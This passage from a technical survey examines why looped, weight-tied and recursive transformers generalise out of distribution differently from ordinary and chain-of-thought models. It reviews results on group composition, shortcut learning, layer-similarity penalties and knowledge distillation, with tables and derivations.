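| A₅, equal parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At equal width, the fully tied model scores lowest on both groups, and partially tied models mostly score higher than both the fully tied and untied models. At equal parameter count, the untied model scores lowest on S₄, and every model with three or more distinct layers fails to learn A₅. A model that got the first two positions right and guessed the rest would score about 0.05.

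*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm* concludes that tying is necessary for learning A₅ and that the architecture's prior, not its expressivity, determines which algorithm the model learns. Its table contradicts the first claim, because the untied model scored higher on A₅ than the fully tied model of equal width. The untied models failed only when they were narrower, and width matters a great deal for learning to combine two operations. On S₅, models with a width of 128 never learned to do this within 40,000 steps, but models with a width of 256 learned it in 6,500.

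The second claim has better support, mainly from the effect of the training budget. Tied models also continued to work serially when given the position information that a parallel algorithm would need. But Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction uses a block of eight layers, while these models had blocks of two or four, so they may have been unable to represent that construction. The evidence that untied transformers learn parallel algorithms comes from earlier work, because the table reports only their accuracy.

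All the scores are also low. The best S₄ result, 0.32, is what a model would get by solving about 19 of the 64 positions and guessing the rest. A model that solves one or two positions per layer can't finish 64 positions in 12 layers, so a lack of serial steps may limit all of these models. The scores are all for 64 elements, so they don't show whether the models performed equally well at the training lengths.

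### Changing the order of training and the starting weights

Other experiments in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm* keep the architecture and change only the training. Ordinary training with one loop per element succeeded on A₅ in 8 of 22 runs and never on S₅. Complexity class can't explain this difference, because both problems are NC¹-complete. But S₅ has more pairs of operations to learn, 14,400 compared with 3,600 for A₅.

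In an operator-first curriculum, the model trained for 20,000 steps on two-element inputs, which taught it to combine any pair, before it saw longer ones. All ten runs then learned S₅ and got at least 92% of inputs entirely right at twice the training length. The architecture could therefore represent a solution that generalised at least that far, and the earlier failures came from training.

Warm-starting, which begins training from the weights of an already trained model, had a similar effect on A₅. Four models that had learned with n loops all kept generalising when retrained with only about log₂ n + 3, and their speed rose from one position per loop to two. Most runs that started from random weights failed even with n loops. The difference therefore lies in which solutions training can reach. Models that were shown one element per loop, to force them to work serially, failed on both A₅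 and S₅.

Within groups of 16 runs that differed only in seed, one of the best predictors of OOD accuracy was whether a model had solved all positions of 32-element inputs within its training budget. Since 32 was the longest training length, this is close to a measure of in-distribution success. Part of the difference in OOD accuracy between these seeds was therefore already visible in their in-distribution performance.

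### How far the regression theorems go

A fact with no late copy and a layer with no work to do have something in common, because in both cases the training loss leaves weights undetermined that matter OOD. The regression theorems of Gatmiry and colleagues, described earlier in outline, put a size on the possible damage. Let α and β be the smallest and largest variances of the inputs, with β at least ten times α. For some training distribution, there is an untied L-layer model with the lowest possible training loss that does badly on every test distribution of a certain kind. If a share p of the test prompts have variances between 8α and (1 − m)β in all directions, its loss is at least

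p · m · d · 9ᴸ⁻¹

where d is the number of coefficients and m is the distance kept from the top of the range. With d = 10 and m = 0.1, shifting one prompt in a thousand is enough to give an eight-layer model a loss of at least 4,783. Always answering zero would give a loss of 10.

The guarantee for looped models also has a size. If the training variances reach all the way to β often enough in every direction, the best looped model in a suitable range of weights has an OOD loss of at most e for all variances between α and (1 − m)β, where

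m = ln(d/e) / L.

For ten coefficients and a loss of 0.01, ln(d/e) is 6.9. The guarantee then covers variances up to 90% of β with 70 loops, but only up to 14% with eight. The theorems therefore show that tying weights can prevent a catastrophic failure, but they guarantee little about the looped model's accuracy at small depths. The experiments, in which looped models were more robust under small shifts, are better evidence for ordinary depths.

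### A proposed explanation from the shape of the loss

In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) offer a different explanation, based on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. They picture the loss landscape as a valley with a river running through it. Curvature is close to zero along the river, and training has to travel far along it to reach good solutions. The other directions form the valley. Their curvatures are similar in a U-shaped valley, but vary widely in a V-shaped one, where some are barely above zero. They conjecture that untied models train in U-shaped valleys and get stuck on the flat floor, while looped models train in V-shaped ones and keep moving downstream.

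Their theorem concerns how hard movement in the valley pushes the weights along the river. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ at every step. The push at each step is proportional to this distance, so the total is proportional to

η[1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + …] = 1/λ.

Two directions with curvature 2 contribute 1 in total, while two with curvatures 0.04 and 4 contribute 25.25. The shallow direction accounts for 25 of that, so steep directions alone would not help much.

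The advantage for looped models follows only if their valleys are V-shaped, and Gong and colleagues support the V shape with measurements on very small models. For one weight matrix, the largest curvature was 2.84 in an attention layer looped three times and 0.83 in the same layer applied once. In a model with three untied layers, the curvatures looked much like those of the single layer, which suggests that depth alone does not produce the V shape.

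The accuracy comparison doesn't hold depth fixed. The looped layer got 72.3% on the training data and the single pass got 69.3%. On longer sequences that were no less probable than the rarest training sequence, the looped layer got 70.3% and the single pass 55.6%. Three passes through a layer provide more serial computation than one, so weight tying may not be the cause of the difference. The account also mainly predicts a lower training loss, which can't directly explain an OOD gap between models with equal ID loss. Gong and colleagues suggest that looped models keep moving along the river after training accuracy reaches 100%, which would be relevant to OOD performance but is so far a conjecture.

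### Larger fixed-depth models on three tasks

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) compares a recurrent model that repeats one block with fixed-depth transformers that have four to 6.4 times as many parameters. The recurrent model is clearly more accurate on only one of the three tasks. All accuracies are averages over three seeds.

The first task is to decide whether a directed path links two nodes in a graph. Both models were trained on paths of up to five edges and reached 100% accuracy in distribution. On longer paths, which were out of distribution, the recurrent model averaged 75% and the fixed-depth model 57%, where chance is 50%. The recurrent model solved paths of six and eight edges but was at chance on paths of ten and twelve. The fixed-depth model got 77% at six edges and was at chance on anything longer.

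Expressivity is the natural explanation. In this task, each node can attend only to nodes it has an edge to, so information travels one edge per layer. A fixed stack can't follow a path with more edges than it has layers, whatever its weights, but the recurrent model can follow longer paths by running its block more times.

The other two tasks do not limit attention in this way. On nested Boolean expressions deeper than those in training, the fixed-depth model reached 97% accuracy and the recurrent model 95%. On chains of family relations described in text, the recurrent model reached 60%, within two points of the fixed-depth model. In-distribution accuracies were also close, so sharing weights brought no clear advantage on either task.

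The two models differed in both parameters and depth, so this result does not show that tying lacks a useful bias. On the Boolean task, the fixed-depth model had 6.4 million parameters, equivalent to about eight layers of the recurrent model's size, while the recurrent model ran its single block for more than twenty steps. The fixed-depth model's extra parameters might hide a benefit of tying, and the recurrent model's extra steps might hide a drawback. An untied model with the same width and as many layers as the recurrent model has steps would separate these effects.

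Chen also found that OOD accuracy on the graph task differed greatly between training methods, even with the same architecture. When training checked only the final answer, a wider version of the recurrent model solved 84% of ten-edge questions. When training also checked the answer after every step, this fell to about 50%. Models trained the second way got 65–69% of twelve-edge questions right after a single step, although no information could have travelled from one end of the path to the other by then. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as the graph's number of edges. The extra training signals rewarded a shortcut here, whereas they had helped the untied model of Sesodia and colleagues to find a step-by-step solution.

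## Restricting what the model can see

Researchers can limit the text a network reads instead of changing its layers. Yang and colleagues compared two arithmetic models that differ in this way. The only difference in their architectures is that the CoT model has a longer table of position vectors, because its texts are longer.

### A fresh context for each subproblem

The recursive model can write a subproblem in a call block or an answer in a return block. When it closes a call block, the system pauses the current text and starts a new one containing only the subproblem, where the model continues with the same weights. When it closes a return block, the system discards the current text and pastes the answer into the paused one. Each text is called a frame, and the active frame is the one the network is reading.

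Evaluating add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10 takes three frames and five stages:

| Stage | Active frame | What the network writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | x := call square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | x := call double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | x := 2, return 4 |
| 4 | square(double(2)), x := 4 | return 6 |
| 5 | add(square(double(2)), 1), x := 6 | y := 1, return 7 |

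The CoT model generates the same calls and returns in one growing text. At stage 5 its context still contains the 4 that double(2) returned, while the recursive model's active frame contains only the 6. Some functions in the experiment call themselves repeatedly, so the working for a short expression can be very long.

Yang, Srebro and Li introduced this design in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) to let models with short contexts carry out long computations. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a different system, in which a model uses code to inspect a long prompt stored outside its context. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that frames of length S allow a number of steps exponential in S, while a single text of length S allows only about S² steps. Recursion therefore adds expressivity when the context length is fixed. This advantage did not affect the arithmetic experiment,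 because the CoT model's context was long enough for the longest workings.

### Description length and the in-distribution bound

Yang and colleagues treat learning as a search for the shortest rule that fits the data, much as the RASP-L conjecture does. They give each function f a description length |f| in bits, which must satisfy the Kraft condition:

Σ 2^(−|f|) ≤ 1, summed over all functions

The condition keeps short descriptions scarce. For example, at most 1,024 functions can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer.

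Suppose a learner picks the shortest function that agrees with the target f* on n random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its ID error is at most

(|f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

To prove this, we give each function h an error limit of (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. A function with error p fits all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). If p is above the function's limit, this probability is at most δ · 2^(−|h|). By the Kraft condition, these bounds add up to at most δ over all functions. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the data is within its limit. The learner's choice h satisfies |h| ≤ |f*|, so its limit is no higher than that of f*.

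For a target with a 1,000-bit description, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.70%. If all N functions in a finite class have descriptions of equal length, each description takes log₂ N bits. Making the class a million times larger therefore adds about 20 bits to each description, which raises the bound only to 0.71%.

The simulation theorem, which shows that CoT can imitate the recursive model, extends this argument to the two models. The imitating transformer counts completed calls and returns to work out which frame each token belongs to. It then adds a large penalty to the attention scores of all tokens outside the active frame. The text inside an unfinished call belongs to the parent's frame until the call closes and to the child's frame afterwards, so the transformer keeps two versions of each token's vector. It needs three copies of each attention head, two of each feed-forward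 network and a fixed number of extra layers.

A rule for CoT therefore needs at most a constant multiple of the bits that the same rule needs for the recursive model, plus a constant, and its ID bound grows accordingly. A factor of two or three could still matter when data are scarce. In the experiment, training sets ranged from 100 expressions to several hundred thousand. The recursive model needed fewer examples to become accurate, but with enough data the CoT model was also nearly perfect. At the largest sizes, the CoT model was slightly better at predicting individual tokens.

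### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

The ID bound holds even for a learner that has found the wrong rule, because the bound concerns only the training distribution. In the earlier example of recognising a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, the learner can either list the qualifying strings or compare the lengths of the two blocks. Suppose that a list takes one bit per symbol and the comparison procedure takes 100 bits.

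| Longest training string | Qualifying strings | Cost of the list | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 bits | List |
| 18 | 9 | 90 bits | List |
| 20 | 10 | 110 bits | Comparison |

With training strings of up to 18 symbols, the learner chooses the list and rejects every longer string that qualifies. With training strings of up to 20, it chooses the comparison and classifies strings of all lengths correctly. The available rules and the preference for short ones are the same in both cases.

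A shortcut can also be a simpler property than the intended one. Yang and colleagues describe a task in which the learner must decide whether two marked nodes lie at opposite points of the same cycle. If the marked nodes in every negative training example lie in separate cycles, the learner only has to check whether a path links them. A learner that does this will wrongly accept two neighbouring nodes.

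When a model works through subproblems, text outside the active frame (the text of the current subproblem) can provide shortcuts. A rule is invariant if it gives the same answer for a training text and for any other text with the same active frame. The recursive model reads only the active frame, so it is always invariant. If it handles a frame correctly in training, it will handle that frame correctly inside any larger problem.

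Theorem 8 gives a condition under which a CoT model cannot be invariant. Let g be the shortest rule that reads only active frames and fits the training data. Let f be a rule that reads complete texts and also fits the data. If f is shorter than g, then f is not invariant.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that f is invariant, and let Π(x) be the active frame of a training text x. The active frame of Π(x) is Π(x) itself, so x and Π(x) have the same active frame. By invariance, f gives the same answer for both, and its answer for x is correct. So f is also correct when given only the active frame of any training text. But f is shorter than g, which contradicts the choice of g as the shortest rule that is correct on these frames alone.

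A CoT model that has learned such a shortcut must therefore fail on at least one subproblem from its own training data when the surrounding text is missing. But the theorem does not show that a shorter shortcut exists in any particular dataset, or that gradient descent would find it. The model may also fail on a text that never occurs in practice. For example, the frame at stage 4 contains a returned answer without the call that produced it, but a CoT model's text always includes the call.

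A footnote in the paper points to a useful control, which is to add every active frame to the CoT model's training data as a separate text. No rule that fits the data could then be shorter than g. If the CoT model's OOD accuracy rose to match the recursive model's, the advantage of recursion would come from the training examples it creates, and hiding text at test time would be unnecessary. The CoT model might still choose a rule that is not invariant, because the theorem's condition is sufficient for that choice but not necessary.

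### Longer workings than in training

The table gives both models' final-answer accuracy in per cent, with the length of the working as a multiple of the 595-token training limit.

| Length of working | Recursive | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (ID) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
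| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Both models scored 100% on problems whose workings were shorter than half the limit. Another experiment limited how deeply calls could nest during training. Beyond that depth, the CoT model's accuracy fell steadily, while the recursive model's stayed high.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other length limits, up to 1,839 tokens, and trained both models under each limit until they reached at least 99% on new expressions within it. The same six-layer CoT architecture could therefore handle workings three times as long as 595 tokens, provided that long workings were common enough to affect the average. This is better evidence than the simulation theorem that the real CoT model could represent the right rule, and it makes a lack of expressivity an unlikely explanation for the 14.2%.

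The gap is still not clear evidence of shortcuts. The models learned a separate vector for each position in the text, and the CoT model's training texts were little longer than 595 tokens. On longer workings, it had to use position vectors that training had never adjusted. The recursive model's position numbers restart in each frame, so it mostly used positions it had been trained on. Untrained position vectors could explain much of CoT's collapse even if it had learned no shortcut. Like the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, the recursive model both hides old text and renumbers positions. Training CoT with spread-out position numbers, as Golowich and colleagues did for sparse parity, would help to separate the two effects.

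The recursive model's guarantee covers only frames that appeared in training. The widest training frame had 115 tokens, and some of the longest workings contained wider ones. Excluding problems with these wider frames raises accuracy beyond five times the limit from 76.4% to 85.0%. A constant error rate per step would have reduced accuracy from 99.6% only to about 97% at these lengths, so accumulated errors do not explain the remaining failures either. Frames of ordinary width with unfamiliar contents may cause some of them.

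An earlier experiment by Yang, Srebro and Li shows why matched in-distribution accuracy matters. They trained small transformers to reproduce a solver's search through positions in 4×4 Go. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the traces and the CoT model 1.0%. But the recursive model also led by 91.8% to 73.4% on searches like those in training, so part of the OOD gap may come from how well each model had learned the original task. The models were much closer in accuracy on the final win-or-lose label (99.2% and 96.9%), because a model can get the label right with an invalid search.

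### Shortcuts planted in the data

To find out what CoT had learned, Yang and colleagues built six training sets in which a shortcut always gave the right answer. The shortcut was visible in the full text but not in the recursive model's active frame.

One set used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long subproblem with result z. Squaring twice gives z⁴, and in training Y was always z − z⁴ modulo 10, so the final answer was always z. If z is 3, z⁴ is 1 modulo 10, Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A CoT model can get this right by copying the 3 from earlier in the text. The recursive model reads only the 1 and the 2, and it can't recover z from z⁴ because the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 are all 1 modulo 10. In the test, Y was random. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but the copying rule still gives 3.

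The shortcut rate is the share of OOD questions on which CoT gives the same answer as the shortcut. All figures are percentages, and each comes from 300 expressions.

| What the shortcut uses | Recursive, ID | CoT, ID | Recursive, OOD | CoT, OOD | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an earlier call | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Number in a hidden intermediate step | 90.3 | 99.7 | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
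| Sum of a subproblem's first three results | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of its last three results | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions of results equal to 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The shortcut rate is stronger evidence than the accuracy gap because it shows which rule produced the errors. Low accuracy alone could come from untrained positions, accumulated small mistakes or missing computation, but none of these would make a model give one particular wrong answer. In the copying test, CoT got 279 of 300 questions wrong and gave the shortcut's answer 278 times. Random digit guesses would have matched it about 30 times. Untrained positions are also unlikely to be the cause because five of the six tests changed only an argument that had made the shortcut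 work, so the OOD workings were about as long as those in training.

The odd-or-even test is an exception because its shortcut rate gives no information beyond the accuracy. The answers are yes or no and the shortcut is always wrong in the test, so every error matches it. The evidence of shortcut use is instead the accuracy of 9.7%, which is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

In the test with a hidden intermediate number, the recursive model's in-distribution accuracy was 90.3%, against 99.7% for the unrestricted model, because the restriction had removed an easy way to get the training questions right. The recursive model still had the higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so its lower in-distribution accuracy does not weaken the case for attributing that advantage to the restriction.

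The recursive model's 87.3% in the copying test also has a plausible explanation. The final addition combines z⁴, which can only be 0, 1, 5 or 6 modulo 10, with one of ten values of Y. That allows 40 pairs, but the training rule produces only ten of them. Most final frames in the test were therefore new, and the guarantee does not cover new frames.

These tests show that CoT follows a planted shortcut that is always right in training, but they do not establish that a similar shortcut caused its failure on long workings, where nobody had planted one. Finding unplanted shortcuts requires a different method.

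### Shortcuts that nobody planted

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) tests for such shortcuts by editing test questions in matched pairs. Its four-layer models took a list of links between nodes and predicted which of two candidate nodes was reachable from a starting node. Training questions needed three to six links, and OOD questions needed seven to twelve. The CoT model did well in distribution but was the worst of the five models out of distribution.

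The method used to generate the graphs left some clues to the answer. For example, the correct first step from the starting node tended to lead to a node with fewer incoming and more outgoing links than the alternatives. Each matched pair reversed this clue while keeping the correct answer the same. The change strongly affected both the CoT model's first step and its final answer. Matched pairs can thus measure a model's reliance on accidental shortcuts, as the shortcut rate does for planted ones.

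Hiding finished work would not remove this shortcut, because the clue is in the links, which a model has to read to choose the first step. Recursion removes only the shortcuts that depend on text outside the subproblem.

Cheng and Zhang also tested the effect of visibility more directly. Two of their models reason by feeding their output vector back in as input for six steps, without writing any words. One can still read the question when it answers, while the other can read only the six vectors. Both were nearly perfect in distribution. Out of distribution, the model that could not reread the question did slightly better, but both did far better than CoT. In this task, how a model reached its answer mattered more than whether the whole question stayed visible.

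### When the hidden text was needed

Hiding text removes every rule that depends on it, including the right rule if that rule needs the text. Suppose a note at the top of a problem gave the modulus for all its arithmetic, and a recursive model didn't copy the note into each call. If the modulus varied in training, the model would make errors in distribution, so the flaw would be obvious. If the modulus was always 10 in training and 7 in the test, the model would have perfect in-distribution accuracy but would be certain to fail on many test subproblems. The restricted class would contain no rule that works for both moduli, so this time expressivity would explain the failure.

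Yang and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their tests. In some versions, the main frame did not contain enough information to determine which of several returned values was the answer, so the recursive model could fail even when no shortcut was visible. They excluded these versions to isolate the effect of visible shortcuts. The six results therefore apply to tasks whose frames contain everything the answer depends on, and they can't show how often real tasks meet this condition.

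They also excluded versions in which the active frame revealed the hidden value in another form. For instance, if the expression had used 3z instead of z⁴, each z would have given a different digit modulo 10. In such cases, the recursive model could learn the same shortcut as CoT. Its advantage comes from the limit on what it can see, and its preference among the rules it can still use is no better than CoT's.

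People also supplied the boundaries between subproblems. The training data specify when to make a call and what to put in it, so the comparison does not test whether a model could find a good decomposition itself. In their earlier work, Yang, Srebro and Li adapted the boundaries to the task. For logic puzzles, they put the original puzzle into every frame so each subproblem could refer to it, and they kept each subproblem's text in the parent frame along with its answer. After training on easy and medium puzzles, this model solved 64% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. They also point out that recursion does not help a model find a fact in a long document unless the relevant passage reaches the active frame.

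PENCIL, another method of removing old text, erases finished work from a single text. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* to train a small transformer on random programs. The trained model correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication. This shows OOD generalisation with a limited context, but attributing it to the limit would require a comparison with a model that keeps its old text.

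Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, similarly argue that a good harness, the software that decides what each call to a language model contains, can make every call resemble the training data even when the whole task does not. This is the practical counterpart of invariance, and it also depends on each call containing the information the model needs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that more recursion sometimes made a model ignore its source text. Asked to find a fictional "magic number" hidden in the text, the model wrote about the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

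A model might also learn what to keep. *Context Language Models* (Koh, 2026) treats the context as a file that the model can edit freely. Reinforcement learning improved a nine-billion-parameter model's score on a search benchmark by 47.6% with slightly less computation. People would not need to supply learned boundaries, but the guarantee would be weaker, because a model that selects what to keep can keep a shortcut, especially if training rewards only the final answer.

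## Keeping the architecture and changing which solutions training prefers

Loops, tied weights and separate contexts all change what a model can compute as well as what it tends to learn. In a complementary test, researchers keep the architecture, and therefore the hypothesis class, fixed and change only how training selects a function from that class. They can change the initial weights, add a penalty to the loss, reorder the data or train the model to imitate a teacher. If the resulting models match in distribution but differ out of distribution, expressivity can't be the cause of the difference.

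A model with two weights is enough to show this. It predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and the right answer is always x₁, so the right weights are a = 1 and b = 0. In training, x₂ always equals x₁, so any weights with a + b = 1 give zero loss. Gradient descent also changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so a − b stays constant. Training that starts from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = ½, while training that starts from a = ½ and b = −½ ends at the right weights. A penalty on b² also leads to the right weights, while a penalty on (a − b)² leads to equal weights. If x₂ = −x₁ in the test, the model with equal weights always outputs zero.

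The sorting experiment with different initial scales and the group problems with warm starts both tested the effect of changing which solutions training prefers while keeping the architecture fixed. A larger test, on language models, grew out of work on looping.

### Loops that supply missing depth

Saunshi and colleagues began with tasks that clearly needed more depth. The table gives fuller results for the addition task described earlier, as the percentage of sums each model got right. Each figure is the best of three seeds, because the researchers wanted to know what each model could express.

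| Model | 8 numbers | 16 numbers | 24 numbers (not in training) | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1⊗1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| (2⊗1) | 85.8 | 71.5 | 49.3 | 38.8 |
| (3⊗1) | 97.2 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 60.7 |
| (1⊗12) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| (12⊗1) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The shallow models do worse as the sums get longer, even at lengths they trained on, so their lack of depth shows up without an OOD test. On symbolic math problems with answers modulo 7, a single layer got 24.5% right. Looping that layer twice raised this to 52.3%, four times to 69.9%, and eight times to 73.2%, the same as eight layers with separate weights.

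Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer needs only ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops to solve the hop task described earlier with p hops instead of four, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In their experiments, one layer looped six times answered 99.5% of 32-hop questions correctly.

### Worse perplexity, better reasoning

The pattern was different in language models. Saunshi and colleagues trained models with up to 24 layers and more than a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They tested the models on four groups of tasks: recalling facts, answering questions about a given passage, solving math word problems, and "reasoning primitives", which are short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=6, b=?". Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns are percentages.

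| Model | Perplexity | Facts | Passages | Math | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24⊗1) | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| (12⊗1) | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| (12⊗2) | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| (4⊗1) | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| (4⊗6) | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The first and third models have the same width and effective depth. The looped one has worse perplexity and recalls fewer facts, but does better on math and primitives. The untied model can represent any function the looped one can, so a lack of expressivity can't explain its lower scores on those tasks. Even a four-layer model looped six times, which has a sixth as many layers of weights, beats the untied model on primitives.

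On isoplots, which compare models at equal loss, the looped model (12⊗2) follows the same line as (12⊗1) for recalling facts and is higher on the other three task groups. But it is also twice as deep as (12⊗1), so the extra serial steps could explain its advantage.

The lead on math also depends on which layers repeat. Another model with 12 distinct layers and an effective depth of 24 looped only its middle layers. Its perplexity of 7.81 was better than that of (12⊗2), but it solved 28.3% of the math problems, slightly fewer than the untied model.

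### A penalty that pulls layers together

To separate the bias from the loops, Saunshi and colleagues took the ordinary 24-layer model and added a penalty for differences between layers. Let L be the number of layers and k the size of a block. For each type of weight matrix G, such as the one that produces attention queries, let θ_G(l) be its weights in layer l. The average similarity between each layer and the one k layers later is

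R_G = [cos(θ_G(1), θ_G(1+k)) + … + cos(θ_G(L−k), θ_G(L))] / (L − k)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Training then minimises

prediction loss − λ · (average of R_G over all types G).

(The published formula has a plus sign, which would push the layers apart. The trained layers ended up very similar, so the minus sign must be what the researchers used.)

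With L = 24 and k = 4, the penalty compares layer 1 with layer 5, layer 2 with layer 6, and so on, as if the model were a four-layer block looped six times. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large λ gives something close to a looped model. At λ = 10, the cosines ended at about 0.98 or higher. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by 20% of that length, so the layers were close but not exact copies.

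| Penalty | Perplexity | Facts | Passages | Math | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| k = 4, λ = 1 | 7.41 | 11.2 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 42.5 |
| k = 4, λ = 10 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| k = 6, λ = 10 | 7.40 | 12.0 | 35.8 | 31.0 | 55.8 |
| k = 8, λ = 10 | 7.43 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 56.3 |
| k = 12, λ = 10 | 7.51 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 50.7 |

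The six language models in this experiment have the same architecture, depth and number of parameters, and they trained on the same tokens in the same order. The learning rate was tuned for the unpenalised model, which if anything favours it. With k = 4 and λ = 10, the penalty hardly changed perplexity but raised scores by 7.1 points on math and 9.7 on primitives. The penalised model did about as well on primitives as the model that actually looped four layers six times, without that model's poor recall of facts. The gains over the unpenalised model must come from which weights training reached.

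The size of the effect is less certain. The results table gives one score per model, with no spread across seeds, so the 5-point drop on primitives under the weak penalty may be noise. However, all four models with λ = 10 scored higher than the unpenalised one on both math and primitives.

The gains are also largest on the easiest problems. The penalty with k = 4 and λ = 10 raised accuracy from about 72% to 87% on primitives that only require looking up a value. On those with one extra link, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", accuracy rose from 23% to 27%. On math problems, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 52.2% on a set that needs a single equation, but only from 2.7% to 3.2% on a set that needs several operations. The penalty seems to help the model use information in its prompt, but there is little sign that it helps with long chains of steps.

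These tasks are also only a rough substitute for OOD tests, because the Pile contains code and mathematics and nobody measured how much the test questions differ from its text. The experiment shows that a preference for some solutions over others can change what a model does at equal loss, but the effect on a controlled shift, such as longer chains, has not been tested.

Saunshi and colleagues leave open why similar layers should help. They see a link with MIDAS, which duplicates layers during training and also improves reasoning at equal loss.

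### Starting from a convolutional network

Older work on images tested how much inductive bias a network's initial weights alone can provide. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each unit depends only on a small patch, and units at different places share weights. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pair of units in neighbouring layers. It can compute the same function as any convolutional network by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the others, but it usually does much worse on images.

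d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used this copying to move a network from the smaller class to the larger one during training. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function, then trained it further with all weights free to change.

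The convolutional network reached about 72% test accuracy, and a fully connected one with standard initial weights reached 55% to 57.5%. Converting the convolutional network before any training gave 62.5%, and this gain came entirely from the pattern of zero and repeated weights at the start. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the data ended up slightly more accurate than the convolutional network itself.

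The converted networks stayed close to their initial weights. The weights outside the original patches never made up more than 8% of the total, measured by the length of the weight vector, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the filters. The fully connected class therefore contains solutions at least as good as the convolutional ones, but training from standard initial weights does not find them. These are in-distribution accuracies, so they show that initial weights can carry an inductive bias, but not that this bias helps under distribution shift.

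A penalty can also lead a fully connected network to learn local connections without having them built in. Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, using a variant of LASSO, a method that drives many weights to zero. The networks reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then the best result for fully connected networks.

### Learning from a teacher with a different bias

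In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A classifier's probabilities contain more information than the labels, and can show, for instance, that a particular 7 looks slightly like a 1. A teacher could not help in the two-weight example, because its answers on the training inputs would equal the labels.

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether a student also learns its teacher's way of generalising. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits, and tested them on digits that were rescaled or moved. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs.

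| Model | Ordinary digits | Rescaled | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no teacher | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Convolutional, no teacher | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |

The second row is an essential control because distillation helps a little whoever the teacher is. Only the further gain in the third row can come from the convolutional teacher's bias. This OOD gain is 6.5 points on rescaled digits and 11.5 on moved ones, between students with the same hypothesis class and nearly equal ID accuracy. The effect is limited, since the student is still 47 points behind its teacher on moved digits.

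Besides changing which solutions training prefers, a teacher narrows the set of solutions that fit the training data, because fewer functions reproduce the teacher's probabilities than reproduce the labels.

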